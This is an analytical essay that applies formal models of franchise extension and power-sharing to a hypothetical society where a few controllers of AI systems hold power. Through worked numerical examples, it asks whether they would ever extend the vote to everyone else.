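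In the model, a ruler stays in office by leading a coalition that holds enough of the country's total power. If the threshold is 60 percent, a ruler who controls 20 percent needs allies with another 40, and a rebellion succeeds if half of those allies join it. A ruler who controls 35 percent needs allies with only 25, and four fifths of them would have to rebel. If the ruler controls 40 percent, all of the allies would have to rebel. As the ruler's own share grows, the allies' threat to rebel becomes less believable, and so does the ruler's promise to them.

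Parties, councils and legislatures help to some extent. They let allies see how much there is to share, so that the allies don't mistake a bad year for cheating and rebel for nothing. With such an institution in place, the ruler keeps the bargain if

δ ≥ c / [c + π·φ·(1 − c)]

Here δ is the ruler's discount factor, c is the share of the spoils promised to allies, π is the chance that a period yields any spoils, and φ is the chance that a rebellion succeeds after the ruler cheats. Suppose c is 0.4 and π is 0.9. If a rebellion has an even chance of success, a ruler with a discount factor of at least 0.60 keeps the bargain. If the chance is one in ten, the discount factor must be at least 0.88. If rebellion can't succeed, the ruler would have to value distant rewards as much as immediate ones, a discount factor of 1, and no ruler in the model is that patient. Since φ is zero for outsiders, a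 self-interested faction would break its promise to them even if it gave them seats in a carefully designed parliament.

Gehlbach and colleagues describe a related model in which rivalry can protect people who have some power. Several people hold different amounts of power and divide a prize in proportion to it, and any group can expel a weaker group. Three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5 form a stable coalition. The two weakest could together expel the strongest, but the person with 3 refuses because the person with 4 would then expel him or her. Adding a million people with no power changes none of these calculations, and the newcomers receive none of the prize.

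A faction could make its promise believable by handing over real power, such as command of part of the security system. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that an arrangement doesn't truly share power unless it includes a transfer like this, so that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. But people who can defend their share by force can also use that force to overthrow the ruler. A faction would take this risk only if it badly wanted outside support, and the selectorate model includes no reason for it to want that support so badly.

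These models all assume that rulers care only about power and wealth. A faction that believed in political equality might keep its word to people who couldn't punish it. Outsiders would then be relying on the values of that faction and its successors.

### How a democracy could end up here

A modern democracy starts with a very large coalition, and the model predicts that its members should fight to keep it large. In the zero-labour example, a member of a coalition of 5,000 has a welfare of 12.7. If the coalition shrank to ten, the welfare of all the other members would fall to 1.4. Leaders always want a smaller coalition, but the members of a large one have strong reason to depose a leader who openly tries to shrink it.

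Boix reports 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with a per capita income above $10,000. He thinks a full democratic crisis in advanced economies is unlikely, partly because elections push politicians to respond when new technology hurts voters. But every rich democracy in that record depended on a large workforce and on human soldiers and police. Boix also argues that democracy's survival depends partly on how hard it is to exclude people from the vote, and notes that governments might one day have a fully robotic police force. He adds that firms that need few workers may resist paying for public education and health, and that owners of AI could use their wealth to capture politicians.

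The selectorate model takes the size of the coalition as given and assumes that everyone abides by it. A leader may need people's support by law, in practice, or both. Voters in a democracy are legally essential because a leader who loses an election must leave office. A dictator depends on soldiers in practice, even if no law gives them a say.

A defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers, officials and workers would otherwise stop cooperating. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that human officials work at every level of government and use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems replaced them, the law would still require elections, but a leader who lost could stay on with the support of the people who controlled the systems. The coalition could shrink through ordinary efficiency decisions, such as an agency automating its payroll or a police force buying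 patrol drones. Nobody would have to propose shrinking it, so its members would have no obvious moment to resist. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, similarly argues in an interview with Qureshi that elections and laws could remain formally in place after they stopped restraining an elite.

Dictatorships already show how much the exercise of power can differ from the formal rules. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik's count, in which about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Boix and Svolik describe the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, as a working collective leadership until Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938. Its formal rules hardly changed afterwards, but Stalin took the main decisions with four to eight people of his choosing, often late at night and without records. When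 ill health kept him away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, power became less concentrated and the rest of the group began to meet regularly under proper procedures, 39 times in 1950 alone.

A vote is binding only if the stronger side can't set aside the result. *Power sharing with weak institutions* (Powell, 2024) finds that where institutions are weak, a powerful elite struggles to limit its own power, even when it might want to. Engineers could perhaps design security systems to obey only the winner of an election, which would make votes count in practice as well as in law. But whoever could reprogram those systems would then hold the decisive power. Voters would have the best chance of spreading that ability widely while the government still depended on their work and obedience. If they waited until it didn't, they would have to rely on its goodwill.

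Controllers might still hold elections after the rest of the population had lost its leverage. In *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016), competitive elections emerge as the best way for ruling elites to share power among themselves, even though citizens can't threaten rebellion and governments don't redistribute income. This leaves open who would vote, and a hundred controllers could hold a genuine election in which only they voted.

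## Why a divided elite might extend the vote for its own benefit

In the selectorate model, hardly anyone in the ruling group gains from giving outsiders the vote. The leader spends a little less on supporters, but everyone else in the selectorate becomes easier to replace. Yet many ruling groups have given the vote to people they had long excluded. Economists mostly argue either that the elite gave way to people who might otherwise have revolted, or that part of the elite expected better policies from a larger electorate.

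### Votes as a promise to people who could revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) gives the best-known account based on revolt. In their account, a rich elite governs a poor majority, which can overthrow it in some years but not in others. When a revolt is possible, the elite can tax itself and pay the poor, or it can give them the vote and let them set the taxes. The elite would rather pay because it can stop once the danger has passed, but the poor know this and may revolt anyway.

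An invented example shows when payments are enough to prevent a revolution. Four fifths of the population earn 50 a year and the rest earn 300, so the average is 100. The government can't tax more than half of income, because people would then move their assets into untaxed work at home. If it taxes half and shares the proceeds equally, a poor person ends up with 75. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys 44 percent of the economy and leaves each poor person with 70 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount, so a revolution is worth 700 to a poor person, and democracy, which provides 75 every year, is worth 750.

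| Share of years in which revolt is possible | Most that a poor person can expect without the vote | Elite's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | Neither pays nor extends the vote |
| Half | 638 | Extends the vote |
| Nine in ten | 728 | Pays whenever revolt is possible |

If revolt is possible in half of all years, the poor expect the payments to stop too often, and only the vote will satisfy them. Once revolt is possible in more than about 78 percent of years, the payments are reliable enough. A well-organised population, which can threaten revolt more often, is therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

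The table's top row describes outsiders in a society run by AI controllers, except that they would not even earn the 50. They can never revolt, so the elite has no reason to make a promise.

The vote works as a promise in this model only because the elite cannot take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume this on the grounds that people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Much of that difficulty presumably comes from the resistance those people would put up, and controllers with automated security would not have that problem.

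### When competition for votes hurts most of the voters

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Lizzeri and Persico argue that an elite might want more voters even if nobody threatened it. They reason that when there are few voters, politicians can win elections by paying some of them and neglecting the rest, even when nearly everyone would be at least as well off with a public good.

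In their main example, put in whole numbers, a society has 200 people with one unit of money each, and only 100 of them, the elite, can vote. The government can collect all 200 units and either hand them out to chosen people or buy a public good worth 3 to every resident. The public good would be worth 300 to the elite as a whole, and the cash at most 200.

Two politicians compete for the elite's votes, and the first to announce a policy promises the public good. The rival then offers slightly more than 3 units to each of 66 voters, which uses nearly all the money, and wins by 66 votes to 34. The first politician could not have avoided losing by promising cash instead, because the rival could have offered nothing to a few voters and used their share to outbid the first politician's offer to everyone else.

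Now suppose that all 200 people can vote. The rival can still afford only 66 votes, which is no longer a majority, so the rival does better by promising the public good too.

| Who can vote | Votes a politician can buy | Winning policy | What the 100 elite members receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 elite members | 66 of 100 | Payments | Just over 3 each for 66 members, nothing for 34 |
| All 200 residents | 66 of 200 | Public good | 3 each for all 100 |

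Thirty-four members of the elite gain 3 units each from the larger electorate, and the other 66 lose almost nothing. If they had to decide before knowing whom the politicians would pay, all 100 would want the extension. The other 100 residents also gain, but they do nothing to cause the extension. Lizzeri and Persico write that their model "does not require any degree of power of the disenfranchised over the elite". They claim only that an elite could have had a reason to act without such pressure, not that there was none historically.

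Half of the money in this example comes from people who can't vote, and outsiders in an AI-run society would have none to contribute. The result still holds without that money. Suppose that the AI systems earn 100 units, the hundred controllers are the only voters, and spending all 100 units on a public good would give each resident a benefit worth 1.5 units. The controllers would together get 150 units of benefit from the public good but only 100 from cash. A politician could still win by paying 66 of them slightly more than 1.5 units each.

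Payments to half of the voters defeat a public good that the electorate as a group would prefer when the good is worth between one and two times its cost to that electorate. If it is worth less than its cost, the voters as a group are better off with the cash. If it is worth more than twice its cost, no politician can afford to pay half of the voters more than the good is worth to them, so it wins even if outsiders can't vote.

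Admitting very few outsiders might change the outcome. In the example with a hundred controllers, a politician can buy 66 votes, so one who relies on payments would lose in an electorate of 134. The controllers could admit 34 outsiders and still exclude everyone else.

That assumes an outsider's vote costs as much as a controller's, but people with no income would probably sell for less. If outsiders would each accept a hundredth of a unit, payments would remain the winning strategy until the electorate passed about 20,000. Lizzeri and Persico expect richer voters to respond less to payments, so an elite that could choose whom to admit would prefer fairly wealthy people. Controllers would therefore have to admit either very many outsiders or a few who were hard to bribe.

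### Who in the elite would want more voters

In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, politicians announce their policies at the same time and can mix payments with any amount of the public good. Voters care about a party's ideology as well as what it offers them. Politicians pay more to groups whose voters change sides easily than to groups loyal to a party, because each unit of money wins more votes among them.

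If the public good is worth little or nothing, the whole elite opposes extending the vote, since newcomers would take a share of the payments. As the good becomes more valuable, politicians spend more on it and have less left for payments, so fewer groups receive any. Eventually most of the elite gets no payments and would gain from any extension, and more from a larger one. The voters who change sides most easily would still lose from an extension. If the public good is so valuable that politicians already spend everything on it, the whole elite is indifferent to extending the vote.

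Even when most voters want more of the public good, politicians don't offer it because many of the unpaid voters would stay loyal to the other party. A politician who moved money from payments to the public good would win over some unpaid voters but lose a larger number of paid voters, who support whichever party pays them more.

Loyalty can also obstruct reform. In a referendum, unpaid voters can approve a larger electorate directly. If a party proposes the change, they have to vote for that party even if they dislike it, and they do so only if they care enough about the future. Politicians also gain the least from courting the voters who want reform.

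In the selectorate model, selectorate members outside the coalition would lose from admitting outsiders, but that result kept the winning coalition at twenty however many people could vote. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, politicians need a majority, so a larger electorate also means a larger coalition, and payments must be divided among more people.

Under this argument, unlike the earlier ones, controllers also have a reason to keep outsiders voting after admitting them. A faction that promised outsiders an income would gain by breaking its promise once it had won. But controllers who wanted outsiders' votes as a check on their own politicians would need that check at every election, at least while the public good remained valuable.

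### What if the losers refuse to accept the result?

The 34 unpaid voters in the example lose everything and do nothing about it, because they accept the result of the election. Ghosal and Proto (2006), in *Enfranchisement, Intra-Elite Conflict and Bargaining*, think much of the argument depends on this assumption.

In the model, the population and its total resources both equal 1, and the public good is worth about 4 to each person. A party can therefore buy the votes of at most 0.25 of the population. That is a majority only if less than 0.5 of the population can vote, so payments win below that threshold and the public good wins above it. With an electorate of 0.4, for example, 0.25 would be paid and the other 0.15 would get nothing. If the unpaid voters could reopen the bargain after the election, nobody would believe a party that promised everything to its own voters. The public good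 could then win without extending the vote.

A hundred controllers could reopen a bargain much more easily than an electorate of thousands could, because they can meet and each might own data centres or weapons that the others need. Thirty-four controllers who had lost an election could threaten to withdraw these assets unless the government bought the public good. The 66 winners would have little reason to refuse, since they would receive about 1.5 either way. If the winners stood to lose something, the losing controllers could compensate them out of the gain.

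Renegotiation might also favour the stronger faction. Ghosal and Proto (2009), in *Democracy, collective action and intra-elite conflict*, find that the stronger of two elites takes the whole surplus in an oligarchy where agreements to share it aren't binding. A faction strong enough to do that could also ignore an election, whether a hundred controllers had voted or a million residents.

Lizzeri and Persico's argument therefore applies to controllers only in a fairly narrow case, when they can bind themselves to an election result but not to a deal about how to spend the money. If they could make a binding deal, they could agree on the public good directly. Outsiders' votes would achieve nothing if the controllers couldn't bind themselves to the result.

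A divided elite might be able to enforce a wider vote even if it can't enforce a ban on favouritism. A list of eligible voters is easy to check, and engineers might be able to build security systems that obey whoever those voters elect. A ban on favouritism is harder to enforce because someone has to decide what counts as favouritism. If a government puts a new data centre in one controller's district, it may be rewarding an ally or it may have found the cheapest site.

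### Admitting allies who want the same policy

Factions may also disagree about what the government should do. In *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004), the elite consists of landlords and industrialists. Taxes pay for things such as railways and schools, which make industry more productive but don't make farms more productive. Landlords want no such spending, and industrialists want a moderate amount. Factory workers want more than the typical industrialist does because productive factories pay higher wages. Farm workers benefit only indirectly and want less than factory workers do.

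Both parties offer whatever the middle voter wants, and each has an even chance of winning. The party in office can't improve its chances by changing the electorate, but it can change who the middle voter is.

Suppose the electorate consists of 40 landlords and 60 industrialists, and every industrialist wants to spend more than any landlord. Ranked by desired spending, the middle voter is about the tenth industrialist. The industrialists' party would prefer the thirtieth, its own middle member. It can get this by admitting 40 factory workers, who want to spend even more and so offset the landlords. It would oppose admitting more workers, because they would push spending higher than its typical member wants.

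Landlords never favour a partial extension in this model. Voters must earn a minimum income, and factory workers earn more than farm workers, so a small extension would admit only factory workers. The landlords' party either keeps the vote within the elite or gives it to everyone, hoping that many farm workers will hold spending down. Llavador and Oxoby think Bismarck made a similar calculation when he introduced universal male suffrage in Germany.

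Without human labour, the link through wages disappears. Economic growth also can no longer give workers the vote by raising their wages to the existing income requirement, as it can in this model. But outsiders could still share an interest with one faction. If some controllers wanted to spend heavily on clean air and others wanted more data centres, outsiders would probably side with the first group, because they would breathe the air and might get nothing from the data centres.

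Outsiders with no income to tax might want to spend far more on clean air than any controller did. But if they made up 40 of the 140 voters, the middle voter would still be a controller, because each outsider would count as one vote on the high side however much spending they wanted. A faction could use outsiders this way with little risk, but it would need only as many of them as it had opponents.

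Voting rights extended this way might not last. In Llavador and Oxoby's model, the party in office can change the voting rule before every election, and their paper describes several governments that took the vote away from people. The extension also lasts only if the other faction tolerates a change it opposes. In a society run by AI controllers, a faction that lost its majority because its rivals had admitted 40 outsiders would have an obvious reason to reject the result.

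Sharing wealth would be a much weaker basis for such an alliance. Acemoglu and Robinson sketch a model in which a middle class gives the poor the vote because both want to tax the rich, although they doubt that this explains the nineteenth-century reforms. In the model, the government shares the tax revenue equally among all residents, so a group gains only if its members earn less than the average resident. Suppose a hundred controllers earn all the income in a society of a million people. The average resident's income is then a ten-thousandth of the average controller's. Even a controller who earns a hundredth of the controllers' average would lose from equal sharing, so would not want outsiders to vote for it.

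### Giving people rights so that they will work

Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, describes a united elite that faces no threat. Its members can seize whatever outsiders own, so outsiders don't produce anything. The elite would be richer if it could promise to leave them something, but nobody would believe the promise.

The elite can get outsiders to work by admitting more members. Members divide the goods they seize, so each gets less as the elite grows, but a public good doesn't have to be divided. Let b be the benefit that each resident gets from one unit spent on the public good. Once the elite has at least 1/b members, each of them gains more from spending outsiders' output on the public good than from sharing it out. Outsiders can see this, so they start to work. The elite therefore admits just enough people to reach 1/b.

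Growing is worthwhile for the original members if

E·[b + (b − 1/N)·y/M] ≥ 1

Suppose the population N is 1,000, the original elite E is 20, and b is 0.01, so that the elite would have to grow to 100. Let M be the raw materials each person owns and y be what an outsider produces by working. If the elite stays at 20 and seizes the raw materials of the other 980 people, each member gets 49M. If it grows to 100, each member gets a public good worth 9(M + y). Growing is therefore better only if an outsider's work produces at least 4.4 times what one person's raw materials are worth.

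Without human labour, y is zero, and the comparison is between 49M and 9M. No other choice of numbers would make the argument work, because the condition becomes E·b ≥ 1, which holds only if the elite already has at least 1/b members and doesn't need to grow. Valuable raw materials make extension even less attractive, because the elite has more to seize. In this case, controllers who wanted outsiders' land would have no reason to give them secure title to it.

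A ruling group that starts with more than 1/b members and divides what it takes equally still prefers public goods, whether or not anyone else works. The leader in the selectorate example switches from cash to public goods at fifty supporters by the same calculation. But the calculation depends on each member having enough power to claim a share, which Langtry assumes even for newcomers. Newcomers receive property rights and a share of anything the elite seizes, but they don't need a vote. Langtry compares this with China's reforms after 1978, which gave farmers and rural businesses more secure property but no say in choosing the government.

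Excluded people decide for themselves whether to work or revolt, and an elite can't fully control those decisions. *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003) studies a broad class of models in which the middle voter of the existing electorate chooses both the current policy and who may vote next time. In these models, this voter extends the vote only if doing so leads citizens to act in ways that benefit him or her. A generous policy today doesn't have the same effect, since citizens expect the same person to choose again tomorrow. They find it more convincing when the next choice passes to someone with different preferences.

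If citizens' behaviour has no effect on the middle voter, the electorate never grows. Jack and Lagunoff give the example of a state religion. People may disagree bitterly about subsidising churches, but if one person's attendance doesn't affect anyone else, the dispute gives the middle voter no reason to share power. In an AI-run society this would be true of every issue, because nothing outsiders did would help or harm a controller.

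This result doesn't apply to Lizzeri and Persico's argument because the voters in their model don't choose policy directly. They depend on politicians, who behave differently when the vote is extended, even if the outsiders do nothing except vote. It doesn't apply to Llavador and Oxoby's model either, because the party in office has different views from the middle voter and enlarges the electorate to get a middle voter closer to its own view.

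### When controllers might want outsiders to vote

The argument that a divided elite would extend the vote only works if controllers already compete for each other's votes, under rules that give ordinary controllers some influence. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, a majority of existing voters can approve an extension. But a leader who needs only twenty of the hundred controllers can ignore the other eighty. Even if all eighty wanted outsiders to vote as a check on favouritism, the twenty who receive the favours would decide.

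The vote would also have to bind both the controllers who lost the election and the politician who won it. Lizzeri and Persico assume that parties keep their promises. But a winner who gained command of the security systems could promise clean air to a million voters and then spend the money on twenty friends. Some other controllers would have to be able to stop this, since the outsiders couldn't.

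Finally, most controllers would have to want a public good that they couldn't easily get in another way. In Lizzeri and Persico's account of Britain, that good was sanitation, because cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Controllers might want protection against engineered diseases for a similar reason, since an outbreak among outsiders could reach them too. Medical care fits less well, because controllers could buy it for themselves and exclude everyone else. Controllers also might not need to extend the vote if one of them were rich enough to pay for the protection and let the others benefit.

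Controllers could also change their own voting rules. In the example where politicians can buy 66 of the hundred votes, requiring 67 votes to win would make the bribes insufficient without admitting any new voters. But if removing a leader also took 67 votes, any leader with 34 loyal controllers would be safe. Admitting 34 outsiders who were hard to bribe would secure the same public good and still let a simple majority dismiss the leader. A controller who feared an entrenched leader more than a few new voters might prefer to admit them, though almost everyone else would still have no vote.

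## Outsiders as insurance for the weaker faction

A faction that expects to lose a power struggle may want outsiders' help whatever it thinks about public goods. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that onlookers often decide a political conflict, so the losing side has reason to draw them in. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of study notes on the book, compares this to a street fight in which the weaker fighter tries to win over the crowd.

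The stronger side in a conflict prefers to keep outsiders out of it. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, pointed out that a side can fix the outcome of a conflict by keeping it so narrow that everyone knows the balance of forces in advance. Lobbying in Washington roughly fits this pattern. Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2008), in *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates*, interviewed more than 300 people about 98 randomly chosen issues. They found that 85 percent of the sides that wanted to change a policy had contacted ordinary members of Congress or their staff, compared with 73 percent of the sides defending it.

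But these lobbyists were appealing to people who could change the law. Schattschneider thought the strategy depended above all on a government powerful enough to intervene. Outsiders can help the weaker faction only if they are able to step in, and in a society run by AI controllers they aren't.

A faction that is already losing has another problem, because the winners can refuse to change the rules. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of the same book, Schattschneider (1960) noted that a majority has an interest in keeping the alignment that created it. The economists Ghosal and Proto avoid this problem in their 2006 model by having two elites decide whether to admit outsiders before either knows which will be weaker.

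### How the insurance works

In the model, two elites of equal size compete for a surplus, and everyone else makes up more than half the population. All three groups are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. The game has three stages.

1. Each elite has an even chance of becoming the stronger one. The elites can give outsiders the vote, but only if both agree.
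2. The elites learn which of them is stronger, while outsiders get only a hint that may be wrong. Each group with a vote proposes a division of the surplus, and the proposal with the most votes wins.
3. Everyone learns which elite is stronger. That elite alone, or any two groups together, can reject the result and bargain again. If bargaining breaks down, each side keeps what it could hold in a civil war, so the side with more force can dictate terms.

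When outsiders cannot vote, the stronger elite takes nearly everything. The weaker elite and the outsiders could defeat it together, but the outsiders have no reason to help because the weaker elite would then keep all the winnings.

The vote gives outsiders a reason to ally with the weaker elite. Outsiders who form a party to contest elections also become slightly better at bargaining, and can keep a small part of what they help the weaker elite win. So the alliance forms, and the stronger elite can no longer get even half of the surplus by fighting.

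An example, using numbers that are not Ghosal and Proto's, shows why both elites might agree to this. Suppose the surplus is 100 and its value to a group is the square root of the group's share. If outsiders cannot vote, each elite has an even chance of getting everything, worth 10, or nothing, worth 0. The expected value is 5, which is also the value of a guaranteed 25. Each elite would therefore accept any guaranteed share above 25, which leaves up to 50 for others.

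The outsiders' share of this depends on how strong the alliance would be. Suppose the alliance could hold the stronger elite to 30. The outsiders, who have a majority of the votes, can then propose 30 for each elite and 40 for themselves. The stronger elite can't do better by fighting. The weaker elite could do better only if the outsiders helped it fight, and the outsiders would lose by helping.

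Outsiders could instead gamble by offering 30 to the elite they think is stronger, offering the other nothing, and keeping 70. If they guessed wrong, the stronger elite would reject the result and the outsiders would get almost nothing. With these numbers, outsiders gamble if their hint about which elite is stronger is right more than about 76 percent of the time. Both elites would then oppose giving outsiders the vote, because each would face an even chance of 30 or nothing.

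Ghosal and Proto prove a general version of both results. Elites that are risk-averse enough always extend the vote to outsiders who know little about which elite is stronger, and never to outsiders who know too much. In their account, weakness and ignorance make the outsiders suitable as "an impartial arbiter between the two competing elites". The argument doesn't depend on a public good that everyone wants. If the elites disagree strongly about where to put one, the government divides up the surplus instead.

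Elites who didn't mind risk would give up nothing, because they would value a 50% chance of 100 as much as a certain 50. How much risk-averse elites would give up depends on what the loser of a power struggle could keep. The table continues the example.

| Loser keeps | Winner keeps | Certain share worth the same to each elite | Most that both would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
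| 10 | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Controllers with well-defended data centres of their own would give up little for insurance, because they might still live comfortably after losing the leadership. Controllers who expected the winner to imprison or kill them would give up much more.

### How little the outsiders might receive

In the illustration, outsiders get 40 because the weaker elite can't reopen the bargain alone. Ghosal and Proto drop that restriction in a 2008 version of the model, and outsiders then receive only what they could extract from the weaker elite after a joint victory. If that amount were 2, the stronger elite would get 30, the weaker elite 68 and the outsiders 2. An elite values an even chance of 30 or 68 about as much as a certain 47. Nearly all the benefit now goes to the elites, although the outsiders are as strong as before.

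The 2008 version also explains how outsiders organise. Joining a party places a burden on each person, and the party achieves nothing unless enough people join. Everyone joins if the burden is light enough for the party to succeed with fewer than half of the outsiders, but nobody joins if the party needs more than half, because each person fears that the others will not join.

Outsiders can therefore protect the weaker elite only if they have the vote and can organise easily. If the elites grant the vote but keep parties illegal or hard to join, outsiders remain too disorganised to help the weaker elite, and the stronger elite takes everything as before. If the elites allow parties but not votes, they leave outsiders out of the settlement, so nobody makes the effort to join a party. Ghosal and Proto cite a dataset in which 147 of the 274 dictatorships between 1950 and 1990 held elections,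 which shows how often rulers grant votes without real freedom to organise.

### India and Pakistan

Ghosal and Proto use the model to explain why India became a stable democracy and Pakistan did not, although both gained independence from Britain at the same time. In India, large landowners competed with industrialists and urban professionals, and neither group clearly dominated. British rulers had widened the split by favouring princes and landlords and holding back Indian manufacturers who might compete with British ones. Provincial legislatures, elected by about a tenth of the population, chose the assembly that wrote India's constitution, and the assembly voted unanimously for universal suffrage.

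Pakistan had a dominant elite, mainly Punjabi landowners, and later had military coups in 1958, 1969, 1977 and 1999. In the model, an elite that expects to be the stronger faction has no reason to insure itself.

The prediction that outsiders gain little also seems to fit India's first decades of democracy. Income inequality hardly fell between 1951 and 1991, and the share of people over 25 with no schooling fell only from 75 percent in 1960 to 60 percent in 1990.

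Ghosal and Proto call this evidence anecdotal, and other explanations are easy to find. The political scientists Ganguly and Fair note that Pakistan's army has long had a central role in domestic politics, and an army able to seize power repeatedly might do so however evenly matched the civilian elites were. In India, outsiders had organised before they had the vote. The Congress party became a mass movement after the First World War, and from 1936 one of its central demands was a constitutional assembly elected by universal suffrage. Indian elites may therefore have been concerned about this movement as well as about each other.

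In India, too, outsiders sided with the weaker elite. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in 1975 and promised the poor more redistribution. Many of them didn't believe the promise and backed the opposition parties, and Gandhi lost the 1977 election. But Gandhi had called that election and gave up power after losing it, and a ruler with automated security would have less reason to do either.

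Outsiders also need to be free to change sides. In Nigeria after independence, each of the three main parties drew its support from particular ethnic groups. When the northern party declared a state of emergency in the west and arrested the western party's leader, ordinary Nigerians divided along ethnic and regional lines instead of uniting against it, and the country went through a civil war that lasted until 1970. AI controllers could create similar loyalties by making different parts of the population depend on different factions for food and income.

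### Where the alliance gets its strength

The insurance works only if the weaker elite and the outsiders are together stronger than the stronger elite. Ghosal and Proto assume this in the 2006 model and justify it in a footnote. They suggest that one elite could organise the outsiders, whose overwhelming numbers would then make the alliance very strong.

In the 2006 paper, a negligible increase in outsiders' bargaining power causes a large change in how the groups divide the surplus. The increase affects only how much outsiders can keep from their own ally. Their potential strength against the stronger elite is already large before they have the vote, and the vote only gives them a reason to use that strength. The result may therefore offer little encouragement to people with almost no power.

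Residents of a society run by AI controllers have no such strength in reserve. Let A be the strength of the stronger faction, B the strength of the weaker faction and O the strength of the outsiders. The alliance wins only if

B + O > A

If machines do all the work and the fighting, O is zero. The condition then becomes B > A, which contradicts the definition of the weaker faction. The stronger faction takes everything whether or not outsiders can vote. Both factions can foresee this, so neither has any reason to give outsiders the vote as insurance.

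Outsiders would need a source of strength other than numbers, most obviously control of some of the machines. A weaker faction can't gain by handing its own drones to outsiders, because its strength, B, falls by as much as theirs, O, rises. Both factions would have to hand some over before they knew which would be stronger.

Suppose the machines would otherwise end up divided 60 to 40, and each faction gives a fifth of its share to the outsiders. The stronger faction then has 48, the weaker has 32 and the outsiders have 20, so an alliance of the weaker faction and the outsiders wins by 52 to 48. The next table shows how much the factions would have to give up under other divisions, assuming strength depends only on the number of machines.

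| Division of machines without the agreement | Share of all machines that outsiders would need |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | Just over 9 percent |
| 60 to 40 | Just under 17 percent |
| 75 to 25 | Just over 33 percent |
| 90 to 10 | Just over 44 percent |

Insurance against a narrow defeat might be practical. Insurance against a rival that pulled far ahead would require the factions to give up nearly half of their machines, and the people who received them could then threaten both factions. A million residents also couldn't jointly command a fleet of drones. They would need representatives to do it, who would become new controllers of AI and might make their own deals with the factions.

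Votes could also matter if some controllers promised to support whichever faction won an election among all residents. If two factions had strengths of 48 and 40, neutral controllers with the remaining 12 could make either one the winner. The outsiders would then decide the struggle, but only while the neutral controllers kept their promise.

### When one vote is enough

A small amount of voting power is most useful when everyone accepts the count. Suppose the security systems obey whoever wins a majority, under one of the rules AI researchers have proposed for who may command such systems. The hundred controllers have one vote each, and the other residents jointly elect a single delegate who also has one vote, so a majority is 51 of the 101 votes.

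| How the controllers divide | Can the delegate change the result? |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Yes, because either faction wins with the delegate's vote |
| 60 and 40 | No, because the larger faction already has a majority |
| 40, 35 and 25 | No, because any two factions have a majority and no faction gets one with the delegate alone |
| 50, 30 and 20 | Yes, if the two smaller factions unite against the largest |

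When the controllers split evenly into two factions, the outsiders' single delegate has as much bargaining power as either faction, because any two of the three can form a majority. If the split is 60 to 40, outsiders would need 21 delegates to make a difference. They would need the same number against factions of 40, 35 and 25, because the closest possible contest, with the two smaller factions allied against the largest, is also 60 to 40.

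Two evenly matched factions might still prefer to break the tie without outsiders. One faction could persuade a controller to switch sides, giving it 51 votes, and the delegate's vote would no longer matter. The delegate's vote is therefore worth no more than the cheapest bribe that would win over a controller.

Without organised factions, the delegate would matter only occasionally. If a hundred controllers each voted independently, with an even chance of going either way, they would tie about 8 percent of the time.

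When there are three factions, a weaker faction can also get this insurance from another faction. If the factions have strengths of 40, 35 and 25 and the largest tries to take everything, the other two can stop it together. Either would prefer to ally with outsiders only if the outsiders were strong enough to matter and asked for a smaller share than the other faction. Ghosal and Proto's model has only two elites, so outsiders don't have to compete with a third faction.

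### Why factions would have to agree early

A faction values insurance less as it becomes more confident of winning. In the first illustration, each elite is guaranteed 30 if outsiders can vote, but if they cannot, the stronger elite takes all 100.

| Faction's chance of being the stronger | Certain amount worth the same as the gamble | Does it accept a certain 30? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 | Yes |
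| 60 percent | 36 | No |
| 70 percent | 49 | No |
| 90 percent | 81 | No |

The faction accepts the deal if its chance of winning is below about 55 percent and refuses if it is higher. In the 2008 version, where outsiders take only 2, the threshold is about 65 percent. Both elites have to agree, so one confident faction can prevent the deal. Both would refuse if each believed it had a 70 percent chance of winning, even though at least one of them must be overconfident.

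Guha and Guha (2011), in *Endogenous democracy?*, object that the argument covers only the rare cases in which nobody knows who will dominate later. They argue that it fits nineteenth-century Britain poorly because the long-run trends in income were clear. It might fit rival AI developers better while the race is close, since none of them can be sure of staying ahead.

That uncertainty could end suddenly. Ghosal and Proto suggest that a jump in the oil price or a new technology might make one elite rich enough to buy guns or hire an army. An AI breakthrough could have the same effect without the elite having to hire anyone. The leading faction would then have no reason to offer outsiders the vote, and the weaker faction, though it would badly want their help, could no longer get the leading faction to agree.

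An early agreement would also have to survive after the elites learn which of them is stronger. In the 2008 model, outsiders organise before then, because the stronger elite would afterwards make organising too hard. Ghosal and Proto assume that an existing party would be too hard for the elite to break up, and they acknowledge that democracy would otherwise not last. Automated security could make breaking up a party easy.

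Factions that expected to compete many times might try to do without outsiders by agreeing to share equally each time and to stop sharing if one of them cheated. Ghosal and Proto doubt this would work. Contests may be so far apart that future sharing is worth little now, and the threat to stop sharing isn't very believable, because both sides would gain by resuming it. If AI gave one faction a permanent lead, there would be no later contest in which the other could punish it.

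Even an agreement made in time could lose its value. Residents might be strong enough to decide a conflict between the factions while they still did much of the work and policing, but their help would protect the weaker faction less and less as machines replaced them.

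## Laboratory and cross-country tests of the theory

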